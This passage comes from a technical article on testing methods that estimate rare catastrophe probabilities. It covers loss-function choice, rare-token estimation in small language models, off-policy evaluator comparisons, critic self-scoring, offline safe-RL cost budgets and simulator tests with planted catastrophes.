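| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 |

The study suggests α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons and α between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. A weakness of the higher settings is that they penalize large overestimates lightly. At α = 3, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, and a method that returned 100% for every question would do as well as one whose estimates were always half the true value. The choice of ε also matters for methods that often return zero. At α = 2, halving ε roughly doubles the penalty for each zero.

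### Rare tokens in small language models

The same study used its loss to compare four estimators in a setting that Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced in 2025. A small language model reads a random sequence of tokens and always outputs the token it considers most likely. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the random input came from eight sources, based on material such as English text, Spanish text and computer code. Wu and Hilton had found the true frequencies by running each model about 4.3 billion times per source. For each source, the study tested 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

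Two of the estimators search for input sequences that produce the token and reweight the ones they find. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had handled these zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

The other two estimators work on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. The *recombination* method splits each activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder. It then pairs every part with every remainder, which turns n activations into n² but assumes that the two vary independently. The *splitting* method, new in the study, fits a probability distribution to the activations. It then moves through a series of levels, each closer to producing the token, much as RareTrap does.

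These are the average losses of the two activation methods:

| Model | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties for errors in either direction, splitting does better on two models and about as well as recombination on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, recombination does better on all three. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates. At α = 2, the penalty is 992 for a thousandfold underestimate and 5.9 for a thousandfold overestimate, so a few severe underestimates can determine which method scores better.

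Neither method was accurate in absolute terms. At α = 1.5, a loss of 17 is equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110, and a loss of 67 to a factor of about 1,300. Agreement between repeated runs was almost no evidence of accuracy. When the study ran both methods five times on the same tokens, the variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in their errors.

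The true frequencies were also uncertain. A token with a frequency of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. After the study removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination under equal penalties, particularly on the two-layer model. Splitting still did better when γ gave the rarest remaining tokens more weight.

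The results also come from very small models, random input and single tokens. They show that the choice of penalty can determine which estimator looks best, but they don't show which would be best for estimating how often a large model helps someone build a weapon.

### Comparing off-policy evaluators

Voloshin, Le and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of off-policy evaluators in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 33 methods on eight simulated problems, including grid worlds, a car climbing a hill, and a driving video game. They varied the length of episodes, how much the policy being evaluated differed from the one that collected the data, and how well the model could represent the problem. They found each policy's true value by running it 10,000 times, and repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

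No method was consistently best. Self-normalised weighting was usually more accurate than ordinary weighting, and FQE did best among the value-based methods when data was limited. A state-distribution method was highly competitive when episodes were long, the policies were very different, and the states could be listed in a table, but it could do poorly when the state was an image. Voloshin and colleagues warn that evaluators can't realistically tune a method's settings on a real log, because they can't tell from the log which settings give the right answer.

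None of the eight problems, as summarised in the paper, involves a rare catastrophe. In six of them, the environment always responds to an action in the same way, so no action could have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The main measure was squared error divided by the square of the true value. This puts different problems on the same scale, but it doesn't remove the advantage of estimating zero, which always scores 1, whereas a tenfold overestimate scores 81.

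Paine et al. and Liu et al. also compared estimates with known values, for simulated robots and language-model agents, but they measured ordinary return or task success. A method's record in any of these comparisons is therefore weak evidence of how well it estimates the probability of a catastrophe. If a policy caused a catastrophe once in 10,000 episodes, even the 10,000 runs that Voloshin et al. used to find the true value would include only about one catastrophe.

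### Scoring a policy with the critic that trained it

Many algorithms improve a policy by favouring actions that a learned value function, or *critic*, rates highly. As the stroke registry study illustrated, this tends to inflate the critic's values, so using the same critic to evaluate the finished policy will usually overestimate how good it is.

Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) had this problem with catastrophe rates in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*. The paper studies ways to adapt a finished policy to a new goal without retraining it, and uses a critic for some preliminary comparisons. It counts a decision as catastrophic if the critic's value for it is below the 10th percentile of the critic's values for the logged actions. By that definition, about 10% of the logged decisions are catastrophes, whatever happened afterwards.

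When the critic used to build the policies also scored them, the policies that maximised its values had the highest returns by construction. Hossain and colleagues call the resulting catastrophe rates "degenerate". Using a separately trained critic didn't remove the problem. It gave three of the policies a catastrophe rate of zero under all four test conditions, compared with up to 7.4% for the original policy. One of the three took whichever action had the highest value. More than 99% of the time, the original policy, which imitated the log, gave that action a probability below 0.1%, so the log probably contained almost no evidence about what those actions would do.

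Hossain and colleagues also ran policies in a simulator, on four robot-control tasks with three goals each. A policy trained for the new goals had better offline scores than the original in eight of the 12 cases. In the simulator, it did better in only two, with an average return of 682 compared with 1,507 for the original. One likely reason is that the critic scored each policy's actions only in logged states, so the scores left out the states those actions would lead to. Hossain and colleagues treat the scores as diagnostics and base their main conclusions on the simulator results.

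### Average cost within budget

Research on offline safe reinforcement learning, which trains policies from logged data under a limit on harm, often uses a set of simulated tasks called DSRL. Each step that breaks a safety rule adds to the episode's cost, and a policy usually counts as safe if its *average* cost per episode is within a budget. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) follows this convention with a strict budget of 5. Its results for each task are averages over three trained policies, each run for 20 episodes.

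This average can be low even when a few episodes cause great harm. If two of the 60 episodes had a cost of 140 each and the other 58 had none, the average would be 4.7, which would count as safe. Even if none of the 60 episodes contained a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of catastrophe would be about 5%.

Averaging over training runs can also hide an unsafe policy. Chemingui and colleagues report that their method was the only one of nine to stay within budget on all eight tasks. On a simulated drone task, its average cost across three policies was 0.68 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so three numbers can have that average and spread only if two are close to zero and the third is about 2. The method counts as safe on that task even though one policy's cost was about twice the budget.

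Haroon and Fleming counted 12 successes on 15 tasks by the same convention. Pooling the episodes from all 15 tasks, they estimated a 22.4% chance of exceeding the budget. A statistical bound on the average cost confirmed only ten of the tasks as safe. The convention is reasonable for costs that add up, such as wear on a machine. It doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe, so an evaluator can't use "safe" in this sense as the correct answer when testing a method for estimating that probability.

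### A test on one's own problem

Published comparisons leave out rare catastrophes, so an evaluator has to build a test that includes them. A simulator is useful for this even if it is too crude to estimate the real risk, because the tester knows the answer to every question about it. The tester can plant catastrophes with known causes, each chosen to reveal a particular fault. The problems from earlier sections could serve as a first set:

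| Planted catastrophe | Correct answer | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Every risky choice has a 1% chance of causing a crash | 1.98% | 95% upper bounds below 1.98% in more than 5% of logs |
| Later risky choices are more dangerous than the first | 3.7% | An estimate of about 2%, from treating all risky choices alike |
| An action is dangerous on ice, which the log doesn't record | 45% if a policy always takes it | An estimate of 0% |
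| An action that the log never contains always causes a crash | No estimate, or a bound that allows for the action | An estimate of 0% |

Each simulated log should be as large as the real one and contain about as many catastrophes. The tester should run the whole procedure on each log, including the labelling and any choice of clipping limit, since these steps can also introduce errors. Whoever operates the method should not know the planted rates. With 1,000 logs, a valid 95% bound should fail at most about 50 times, and 62 or more failures would be good evidence that something is wrong. The shortcut of adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate would fail about 200 times.

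Before seeing any results, the tester should decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and choose a loss function to match. The comparison should include deliberately useless methods: one that always returns zero, one that always returns 100%, and one that returns the logging policy's catastrophe rate. If a useless method wins, the tester should change the loss function. If only the method under test fails to beat the useless ones, the problem is in that method.

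A simulator can test an evaluation method only against dangers that its designers thought to include. Evaluators can partly check the method on real data by treating one group of decision-makers as the new policy. For example, they could use the records of one team of doctors to estimate the death rate under another team, then compare the estimate with the second team's actual death rate. The comparison is fair only if the two teams treated similar patients, or if the records show how their patients differed.

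The last check is to write down predictions before release, as OpenAI did when it forecast how often its new models would misbehave. Haroon and Fleming wrote down some of their predictions and decision rules before running their experiments, and reported the results whether or not the predictions held. A useful record includes the expected rate, the exact definition of the event, how long events will be counted, and what result would show that the method had failed.

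In the running example, an evaluator who wrongly forecast a catastrophe probability of 0.5% for the learned policy would expect two or three catastrophes in the first 500 episodes. The policy would cause about ten, which would be extremely unlikely if the forecast were right. But this test requires letting those ten catastrophes happen. It is better to also predict earlier, less harmful events, such as near misses, and to agree in advance on how many would halt the release.

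When catastrophes are very rare, even a long safe record can't confirm the forecast of their probability. By the rule of three, 10,000 safe episodes are consistent with a catastrophe probability as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level.
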